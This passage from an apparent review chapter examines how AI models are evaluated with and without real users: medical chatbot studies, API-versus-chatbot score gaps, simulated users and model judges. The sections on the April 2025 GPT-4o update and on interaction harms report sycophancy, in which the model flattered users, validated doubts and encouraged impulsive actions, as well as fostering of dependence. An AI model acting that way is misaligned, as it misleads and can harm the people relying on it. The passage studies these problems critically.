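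Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group could use any method they normally would, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

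When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

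The researchers also checked how often each model mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation:

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The drop from about 95% to about 69% happened because the models often lacked important details or misinterpreted them. The further drop to less than 35% happened because participants often left the right condition out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants had to choose among them. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Since a longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition, part of the gap may exist because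 participants listed fewer conditions.

Command R+ was the weakest of the three models when it had the full scenario, but it mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation. The margins of error are about six points, so this reversal could be due to chance.

Bean, Payne and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores had little connection with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results did not closely match those of real people either.

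*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls part of this problem the "preformulation gap". A typical medical test gives the model a case that someone has already written up, with the important symptoms included. Patients have to decide what to mention, and they may hear other people's opinions first. The paper cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which advice on borderline cases changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms.

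People with medical training may find these tools easier to use. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 students diagnosed patients with or without a language model. Those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, which would help with both problems that members of the public had.

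The data in the study of the public are from August to October 2024, so the models are old. Participants read about common conditions instead of having them, which may have made them less careful. A newer model might ask better questions and give clearer advice, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that it did, because exam scores had so little connection with users' results in this study.

### The same prompt in a real account

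Even the first message in a chat can get a different answer than it would in a benchmark, because a chatbot may add information about the user, such as details saved from earlier chats. Evaluators usually send each benchmark question without any history, through an API that lets their software use the model directly.

For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to log into their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and copy back the replies. They compared these replies with those they got by sending the same prompts repeatedly to the same models through the API. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, and four came from benchmarks.

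Replies in users' accounts were more varied than replies through the API on all nine recommendation prompts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but 35% of the time in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. In users' accounts, the models gave all four possible answers to one multiple-choice question about medicine.

The variety in recommendations could be an improvement, because people have different tastes. Variety is harder to defend on a medical question with one right answer. But the researchers chose benchmark questions on which the models already gave varying answers, and four questions are too few to show how much a whole benchmark score would change. The study also can't separate the effect of a user's history from other differences between a chatbot and an API, such as hidden instructions from the company.

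In a later experiment, reported in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) removed most of the personal history by setting up new accounts, turning off memory and opening a fresh chat for every question. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, sending each question to the chatbot and the API seconds apart.

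Scores were still an average of 3.4 points higher through the API, and all seven systems did worse as chatbots. The systems' API ranking only partly predicted their chatbot ranking, with an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%.

Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API version barely changed the difference in accuracy. Some of the difference might exist because companies ran different models in the chatbot and the API, which the researchers couldn't rule out. Neither experiment included a second message from the user, so these differences exist before a longer conversation has any effect.

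### What a transcript leaves out

Having raters read real conversations is better than having them judge isolated replies, because they can see contradictions and whether the model responds to objections. But the raters still don't know what the user needed. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 of their medical conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. They could tell because they had the full scenarios. Someone reading an ordinary conversation wouldn't know that the user had forgotten to mention a stiff neck, and might give full marks to sensible advice about a tension headache.

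A transcript also records only one of the ways a conversation could have gone. In the medical study, two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A rater who saw only the second conversation would have no reason to suspect a problem. The ending can also be ambiguous, because a user who stops after two replies may have found the answer or given up.

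A rater also can't see what happens afterwards. A student may get a clear explanation of a proof and be unable to repeat it the next day, or someone may act on a wrong answer because the previous ten were right. Researchers have to observe decisions to study this kind of reliance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 doctors made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions. The invitations didn't reveal that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. Rating the model's answers could have identified the wrong ones, but it couldn't have shown how many doctors would follow them.

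Evaluators could instead ask the users, who know what they wanted but may not know whether they got it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model's performance did not significantly predict how people's scores changed on either of two questionnaires about their attitudes to it. The paper concludes that users' ratings reflect their expectations more than the model's performance. People can also enjoy a conversation that is bad for them, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

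### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

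OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

- **Offline tests**, which include sets of questions on mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some thought it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
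- **User feedback** came from an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI compares versions in these tests using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it.

The experts were uneasy about the update, but the other checks gave good results. The company released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

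The update also trained the model on user feedback, by adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings to judge the updated model in the A/B test. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, training on their approval makes a model more agreeable, and testing for approval makes this look like an improvement.

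In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a reply that supports their plan to quit their job that evening, whatever they think of it a month later. Even rare harm matters because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million a week, so a reply that badly misled one user in 100,000 would affect 5,000 people.

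This is one case, and the account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which doesn't give the test results. It is also easy to side with the expert testers in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell how much weight a vague doubt deserves. The case does show that a model can have a serious fault even when its benchmark results are good and its users are satisfied.

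OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and can block a release over such problems. But testing through an API may understate sycophancy. One benchmark in the study by Wang, Baumann and colleagues pairs posts about personal disputes, with the moral positions reversed in the second post. A sycophantic model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API than as a chatbot, the largest difference in the study.

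### Harms that build up over repeated use

Sycophancy can be visible in a single reply if someone is looking for it, but other harms may not be. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these with a hypothetical student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes the usual safety tests, but the student gradually becomes dependent on the companion and lets it influence more of their decisions.

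They suggest that repeated exposure to slightly biased answers might change how a manager judges job applicants, and that sympathetic replies that would be harmless once might lead to an unhealthy attachment if repeated. Some behaviour also appears only after a few turns. In earlier tests with simulated users, for example, they had seen a model claim to have human desires.

More single-turn tests could catch some of this. If a model always slightly favours one group of applicants, a large enough sample of its replies will reveal the bias. But if the manager's own judgement changes, so that they make biased decisions even without the model, the evaluator has to measure the manager's judgement directly, because the model's replies can't show that change.

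Ibrahim and colleagues argue that current evaluations have three weaknesses here. Most are static, meaning they judge each reply separately. They assume a single typical user, although people differ in age, expertise and state of mind, and models may adapt to them. They also measure a model's capabilities rather than its effects on people. A rater might correctly label a message as manipulative, for example, but the label doesn't show that the message changed anyone's mind.

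On this view, rating single replies is a static evaluation even when people do the rating. An automated test could count as interactive if it captured how a conversation develops and researchers had checked its results against effects on real users.

Their alternative starts with a realistic purpose, such as seeking emotional support, and a hypothesis about how the model's behaviour might affect the user. Researchers then vary that behaviour and measure the effect. To find out whether sympathetic replies cause dependence, for example, they could randomly assign people to a warmer or a more neutral chatbot for a month, then compare how often each group used it, how they felt and whether they still turned to friends. Records of real conversations can supplement such experiments. Researchers have combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the people who had them, although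 companies seldom share such data.

Such studies are slow, and a month-long experiment may end after the company has replaced the model. They also raise an ethical problem, because researchers shouldn't make people dependent on a chatbot in order to measure dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simulated users for some of the riskier cases. Once experiments have shown that a particular behaviour harms people, evaluators could also look for that behaviour with cheap static tests.

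Their paper argues for a kind of evaluation but doesn't measure how common these harms are. Some may be rare or small, but good scores on existing tests aren't evidence of that, since those tests wouldn't detect the harms either way.

### Where tests without users still help

Other research suggests that ordinary benchmarks predict people's preferences quite well. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, tested four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 160 benchmarks and in human evaluations. More than 2,000 people compared the models' replies with GPT-3.5's on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer dialogues. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences, except on safety, where models that scored higher on most benchmarks tended to do worse.

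Four models from one family are a weak basis for a general rule. The larger versions probably do nearly everything better, so almost any two measures of quality would rise together. The pattern may not hold among models of similar size from different companies, which many buyers have to choose between. The people who judged the longer dialogues also hadn't taken part in them. The study therefore shows that benchmarks can predict ratings of transcripts, but not whether they predict what users get out of a conversation.

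Experiments with people at work provide more direct evidence that users benefit from better models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks and randomly assigned them one of 13 models or no model. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Merali measured computing power instead of benchmark scores, but the two usually rise together.

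A second experiment had more mixed results. Merali (2025), in another paper called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Access to a model raised the average grade for their work from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. But people didn't do better work with newer models, even though the quality of the models' own output kept rising.

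Merali suggests that people aim for a certain standard and stop when they reach it. The payment scheme may have encouraged this, because a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a 7. Still, the average was well below 5, so many participants had a reason to do better. A benchmark would have correctly predicted that newer models save time, but would have been misleading about the quality of the finished work.

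Scores from tests without users are most useful when the differences between models are large, as on the knowledge test that ranked systems almost identically whether it tested them through the API or as chatbots. They also help rule models out, because a model that can't identify a condition from a complete description is unlikely to identify it from a vague one.

Tests of a model by itself are even more relevant when it works alone. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want the field to concentrate on teams of people and AI, but they accept that a self-driving car needs thorough testing by itself. The same applies to an agent that fixes software overnight. As in a conversation, the agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions, since the error messages it sees come from the code it has just written. But a computer can produce those messages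 automatically, by the same rules for every model, whereas no program can exactly simulate a person who is confused, impatient or mistaken.

Much of what people do with models lies between these two cases. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, classified 52% of tasks as helping a person with their work. Even when a task counts as delegated, the person may have chosen one that suits the model and corrected its mistakes along the way, and a test of the model alone would leave out that help.

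Kulveit and colleagues propose screening models with cheap standalone tests, using substitutes for human users while developers are improving the models, and testing systems close to release with real participants. Paying participants need not be expensive. The medical study paid 1,298 people £2.25 each, or about £2,900, and the main *ChatBench* study paid 650 people $3,250 in base pay. Neither figure includes the researchers' time, but both are lower than the $5,699 it cost to run Claude 5 once on five agent benchmarks.

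## Simulated users and model judges as substitutes

Tests with real users take time to arrange, and nobody can hold exactly the same conversation with a second model. Many evaluators therefore use language models in place of people. A user simulator writes the user's messages, and a model judge scores the replies or the whole conversation. An evaluator can also use just one of the two, for instance by giving a simulated user a problem with a known answer, so that no model judge is needed.

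### Models that test one another

In *Beyond Static Datasets*, Li and colleagues replaced both the user and the rater. Their framework, DeepEval (no relation to the software library of that name), puts models into a game or a joint task and scores how each one does:

1. A referee, itself a language model, explains the rules. Each model has an anonymous ID, so that none can exploit what it knows about a rival.
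2. The models send their messages to a shared pool instead of directly to one another. Everyone due to speak in a round does so before anyone reads the new messages.
3. The referee passes on the messages that each model may see and decides whether the task is over. If not, another round begins.
4. At the end, the referee turns the record into a payoff for each model, such as money won or a mark out of ten.

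Chance affects any single run, so the evaluator repeats the task and averages the payoffs. If every model has the same role, and v(i, j) is model i's payoff in run j out of M, then:

score of model i = [v(i, 1) + v(i, 2) + … + v(i, M)] ÷ M

If the roles differ, each model gets a separate average for each role:

score of model i in a role = its total payoff in that role ÷ number of runs in that role

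This answers the complaint that a benchmark tests a model in only one role. Li and colleagues tried the framework on four tasks, with models from 2023:

- In the public goods game, players choose how much money to put into a shared pot. The referee multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing.
- In idiom solitaire, players take turns to name a Chinese idiom that starts with the last character of the previous one.
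- In code review, one model writes a program and another corrects it until they agree.
- In machine translation, one model translates and another proofreads.

Payoffs in the public goods game may reflect good strategy, but they don't show which model will help a user more. With four players and a multiplier of 1.2, a dollar in the pot returns 30 cents to each player, so the contributor loses 70 cents and the others gain. In any one round, whoever gives least earns the most.

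The code-review scores have a different problem. These are the marks that each programmer earned with each reviewer:

| Programmer | Reviewer: GPT-4 | Reviewer: ChatGPT | Reviewer: Claude 2 | Reviewer: PaLM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 8.96 | 8.97 | 8.99 | 8.97 |
| Claude 2 | 8.73 | 8.83 | – | 9.01 | 8.86 |
| ChatGPT | 8.57 | – | 8.94 | 9.04 | 8.85 |
| PaLM | 8.20 | 8.96 | 8.78 | – | 8.65 |

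The averages differ by at most a third of a point, and the choice of reviewer makes a larger difference. PaLM scored 0.76 points higher with ChatGPT as its reviewer than with GPT-4. Every programmer paired with GPT-4 as reviewer got its lowest mark in that pairing, perhaps because GPT-4 pointed out more faults. GPT-4 was never paired with itself, which raised its average. With the two reviewers they shared, Claude 2 and PaLM, GPT-4 averaged 8.98 and ChatGPT 8.99, so GPT-4's lead disappears.

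Li and colleagues took the programming problems from MBPP, a benchmark with unit tests, but had a judge mark the conversations instead of using the tests. They report no comparison with human ratings, so it is unclear whether a mark of 8.97 reflects better work than 8.65. The reviewer is also a poor stand-in for a user. It can program and sees the full task from the start, whereas a real user may be unable to read the code and may still be working out what they want.

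### Turning fixed tasks into conversations

Later researchers kept the answer keys of existing benchmarks and changed how the user asks the question. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits each question into pieces that the user gives over several messages. One example is a school problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions his sister, his speed, the target of 60 and the melting in later messages.

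GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It is given all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation and rewording it to sound natural. Software scores each answer from the model being tested. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or all the pieces have been revealed.

Laban and colleagues split 600 questions into pieces, drawing on six tasks that included code, database queries and summaries, and tested 15 models ten times on each question. The roughly 200,000 conversations cost about $5,000. As a control, they also gave the models all the pieces at once in a list. Scores on the lists averaged 95.1% of those on the original questions, so splitting the questions had little effect by itself. When the models received the pieces one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1 dropped from 96.6% to 72.6% on code, from 91.7% to 70.7% on mathematics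 and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries.

The models often answered too early, guessed the missing details and then stuck to their guesses. Repeating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below its 93.0% on the original questions. The model had all the information by then, but its own wrong answers were also still in the conversation.

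Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to unreliability. For each question, they define a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score over ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% in conversation, while unreliability more than doubled. These measures are crude for four of the six tasks, where answers are simply right or wrong. A model that succeeds in eight runs out of ten and one that succeeds in two both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so a large loss of ability can look like a loss of reliability.

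Laban and colleagues think their test is easier than real use because the simulated user eventually supplies every detail and stays on topic. It may also be harder in one way, because a real person who noticed a wrong guess could say so, while the simulated user only supplies the next piece. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and training can reduce the problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, rewarded a model for right answers and for declining to answer while pieces were missing. Performance on split questions rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

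Users also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) presents a test in which the user can reveal a detail, revise one or switch to a related task. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, add that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table.

They build each conversation backwards. The original benchmark question becomes the user's final request, and a language model invents earlier details and tasks that could have led to it. The original label still fits the final answer, so nobody has to write a new one. The table compares scores on the original questions with scores after two changes of each kind:

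| Benchmark | Questions | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 200 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 98.0% → 82.0% | 96.5% → 78.5% |
| Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | 100 | 80% → 71% | 75% → 72% | 76% → 53% |
| Search (BrowseComp+) | 100 | 65% → 57% | 51% → 40% | 36% → 15% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 50 | 86% → 80% | 86% → 84% | 76% → 76% |

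The mathematics results are the clearest, because the drops are large and the sample is the biggest. On software repair, GPT 5.5's loss amounts to three tasks, while three other models, including GPT 5.1, fell to zero. GPT 5.1 used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching files. DeepSeek had an allowance of 200, so its unchanged score isn't directly comparable.

Scores fell most when the user switched tasks. On mathematics, GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when the user only revealed details late, 97.0% when the user only revised them, and 87.5% when the user switched tasks. The 96.0% is three points below its score on the original questions, whereas GPT-4.1 lost 21 points in the earlier experiment. Newer models may be better at waiting for details, although Tack and colleagues also withheld fewer details.

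The main experiment generates the user's messages from fixed rules, with openings such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". The messages don't depend on the model's replies, so every model faces the same requests. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the test a static benchmark with several turns. It can measure whether a model keeps track of changing instructions, but not whether a better first reply would have made the later messages unnecessary.

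### How simulated users differ from people

A simulator that reacts to the model avoids this limitation, provided it reacts as a person would. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulators do so in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

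The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators were easier to deal with because they gave full details at once and seldom showed impatience. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulator would add an email address, order number and date. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

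To measure such differences, Zhou and colleagues used the Dice coefficient:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) ÷ (sum of the two rates)

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and simulated users played by GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a similarity of 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3, or about 48 out of 100. An overall index combines many such comparisons with differences in task success and in users' ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, while comparisons between separate groups of people scored 92.7. More capable models weren't consistently better simulators. In a small trial, adding a description of how people behave to GPT-5-mini's prompt made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

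People also disagreed with τ-bench's own scoring, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, since customers can't see a wrong entry in the database and other researchers have found faults in the benchmark's tasks. But replacing the simulator with people wouldn't by itself make the test measure what customers want.

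Easy simulated customers may change the ranking of agents as well as raise their scores, because an agent that is good at calming annoyed people or questioning vague ones gains nothing from that skill when the customers are calm and precise. The main study used one agent, so it can't show how often the ranking changes. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) treats reliable comparison of agents as a separate requirement from realistic behaviour, and a simulator could meet one without the other. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full test with simulators, then repeating a smaller mix of easy and hard tasks with people to see if the ranking stays the same.

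Their human customers were also playing a role, with goals the researchers had set. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user can't decline its goal, whereas a real shopper may decide not to buy. Telling the simulated user to leave when annoyed may not be enough. *ConvApparel* (2026), which presents 4,146 conversations about buying clothes, tried an instruction of this kind and still found a gap between the simulator and people. Some of its conversations are with deliberately bad shopping assistants, so that researchers can test whether a simulator's reactions change with the quality of the service as people's do.

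Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined one such reaction in people with goals of their own. WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang took about 1,800 in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said, then had simulators write the user's next message. The table shows how often that message disputed the assistant's reply:

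| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users objected more when the assistant disagreed with them, while Luna objected equally often whether or not it disagreed. Sonnet and Opus also objected more when the assistant disagreed, but they objected far more often than people did. The figures for these two Claude models come from only 200 conversations.

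Playing the user, Luna mainly objected to replies that another model had judged incorrect. It disputed 58.1% of replies that endorsed incorrect claims and 16.2% of those that endorsed correct ones. In one conversation, the real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it was wrong.

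This matters for tests of sycophancy, in which a simulated user presses a model to change its answer. A simulator like Luna mostly applies pressure when the model is wrong and should give way. Real people also argue with correct answers, which is when sycophancy is most dangerous. Showing Luna examples of real users' messages didn't fix the problem. Training a simulator on real conversations may work better, as Chang, Anderson and Hofman found with ChatBench.

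The exact rates are uncertain because language models labelled the conversations, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the messages it had written. Luna was also less sensitive to disagreement than people were when a second model was the judge, but there was almost no difference with a third.

### How a model judge scores a text

To score a text's coherence, an evaluator gives the judge the text, a definition of coherence and a rating scale, and asks for a number. The prompt may also include the source article, a reference answer or a few scored examples. To get a comparative rating, the evaluator gives the judge two texts and asks which is better.

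Some methods average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 10% probability to a score of 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the result is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5, or 4.2. This separates texts that would otherwise all get a 4, but like averaging human ratings, it assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced.

The prompt can change what a judge measures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* compares three studies that tested judges against *SummEval*'s human fluency ratings. One study gave its judge a three-point scale instead of the raters' five-point one, and a new definition of fluency that included word choice and punctuation. Another used the original definition but called the lowest score "disfluency", a term for broken speech. The third gave no definition and asked for a score from 1 to 10 or a choice between two summaries. A weak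 match with the human ratings could mean that the judge was poor or that its prompt set a different task from the raters'.

Even with a good definition, model judges can mix up criteria, as human raters do. The same paper cites research in which models replaced the definitions in their prompts with their own interpretations and confused fluency with relevance.

### How well judges agree with people

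The agreement varies so much between tasks that a single figure would mislead. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-judged items. They gave 11 models the raters' original instructions where these were available. The table shows some of GPT-4o's correlations with people's combined ratings, beside the average correlation for one human rater:

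| Material judged | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Everyday dialogue | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| English–German translation (2020) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Conversations about set topics | 0.26 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o was more useful than an extra rater for recipes and much less useful for conversations about set topics. It averaged 0.50 across all the datasets with graded scores, the highest of any model, but no model was best at everything. On the expert ratings in *SummEval*, GPT-4o averaged 0.35 and the open model Mixtral-8x22B averaged 0.54. Asking judges to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

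Bavaresco and colleagues also found that model judges agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and more on text written by people than on text written by machines. Both findings are a problem for evaluators, who mostly want to judge machine text and would often like to replace experts. The judges tested date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Model judges look particularly weak at rating fluency and coherence. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) gathered comparisons of model and human ratings from 70 papers. The judges matched people moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4, with wide variation between studies.

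Part of the weakness may lie in the human scores. Measurement error lowers any correlation, according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of judge's scores)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the judge's scores 0.95, even a judge that measured exactly the right quality would have a correlation of only √(0.5 × 0.95), or about 0.69, with the human scores. Modern texts are also nearly all fluent, which lowers correlations for fluency because there is little variation to detect. A correlation of 0.4 for fluency is therefore not proof that judges can't recognise bad sentences.

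Model judges sometimes fail even when human raters agree closely. In September 2026, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 300 answers that nine people had also scored. The people agreed unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. LLaMA gave the same score in all three attempts for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the human average were only 0.275 and 0.340. On a scale from 0 to 100, LLaMA scored answers 23 points too high on average, and Qwen almost 10.

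The title uses "reliability" to mean agreement with people. In the usual sense of the word, these judges were highly reliable but not valid. They were also small, old models, and they scored answers from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so their correlations are weak evidence about the best current judges.

### What a judge can add

The main attraction of model judges is their price. In the earlier example, crowdworkers charged $9,000 to score ten models' answers to 500 questions on two criteria. A model judge would produce all 10,000 scores for $100, assuming 1,000 tokens per score at $10 per million tokens. It can also rescore old outputs under a new definition in an afternoon. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* cites earlier work in which stronger judges agreed substantially with people's preferences. A judge that often misjudges single texts may still rank models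 correctly over hundreds of texts if its errors are random.

Model judges also have systematic biases. They may favour the first answer, longer answers, or text that resembles their own. An evaluator can address the order bias by asking twice, with the answers reversed the second time. Leniency is harder to spot. After τ-bench conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had finished the task. People have biases too, such as favouring confident answers, so agreement with human ratings isn't always desirable.

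A small sample of human ratings can correct a model judge's average score. Suppose a judge gives a model an average of 4.2 over 10,000 answers. People rate 200 of these answers and give them an average of 3.7, while the judge's average on the same 200 is 4.1. The judge scored the sample 0.4 points higher than people did, so subtracting 0.4 from 4.2 gives a better estimate for the whole set, 3.8.

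The value of the judge then depends on r, its correlation with people on individual answers. If the judge has scored a very large set, and the evaluator gives its scores the best possible weight:

equivalent number of human ratings = actual number ÷ (1 − r²)

If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with human ratings, combining them with 200 human ratings is about as precise as using 1,050 human ratings alone. At 0.4, the typical correlation for fluency, the combination is only as precise as 238 human ratings. If such a judge's scores varied as much as people's, the simple subtraction above would be less precise than ignoring the judge. The judge saves a lot of money only where it agrees closely with people, and an evaluator needs human ratings to find out where it does.

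Many researchers who use model judges don't compare them with people. Schmidtová and colleagues found modern model judges in 19 text-generation papers in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. As mentioned earlier, 38.6% of these papers reported no human evaluation. Yang and colleagues, who used language models to read the papers instead of searching for keywords, found judges in 46% of the 2025 papers they analysed and human evaluation in 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, about a third of those that used a judge, compared it with people.

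The figure of 224 is a lower bound, like the other keyword counts. Neither study shows that model judges are simply replacing people. After accounting for year, venue and task, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. This may be because researchers who take evaluation seriously use more kinds of it.

### Evidence from usage logs

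Researchers can also evaluate models from records of ordinary use, without simulators or paid raters. A program can check the user's next message after each reply for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, or of trouble, such as a correction or a reworded request. The users have real goals, and a popular service collects more conversations in a day than researchers could pay for in any study.

A model judge can easily miss users' objections. Of the messages that Huang's judge marked as objections, 88% also had negative-feedback labels from people, but the judge found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public set. Users who say nothing are a larger problem, because most satisfied users and many dissatisfied ones never comment on an answer.

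Objections may also be a poor guide to correctness. After a clear challenge, the real users in Huang's study objected 19.3% of the time when the assistant seemed right and 23.8% when it seemed wrong. The gap was wider with labels from a different model, at 13.8% against 26.6%, so users do notice some mistakes, but they also often objected to correct replies.

A company that tried to reduce objections could therefore make its model more sycophantic. If a model challenged half of the questionable claims it received and endorsed the rest, users would object to about 14.4% of its replies at Huang's rates. If it endorsed everything, the figure would fall to 8.2%, and the model would seem to have improved. The real effect may be smaller, because Huang selected explicit challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, users objected to only 8% to 10%.

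Comparing two models' logs is also difficult because the models may have different users with different requests. A model that attracts experienced programmers will get harder questions and sharper criticism. Assigning users to models at random removes this difference, but usually only the company that runs the service can do that.

### Interactive tests also saturate

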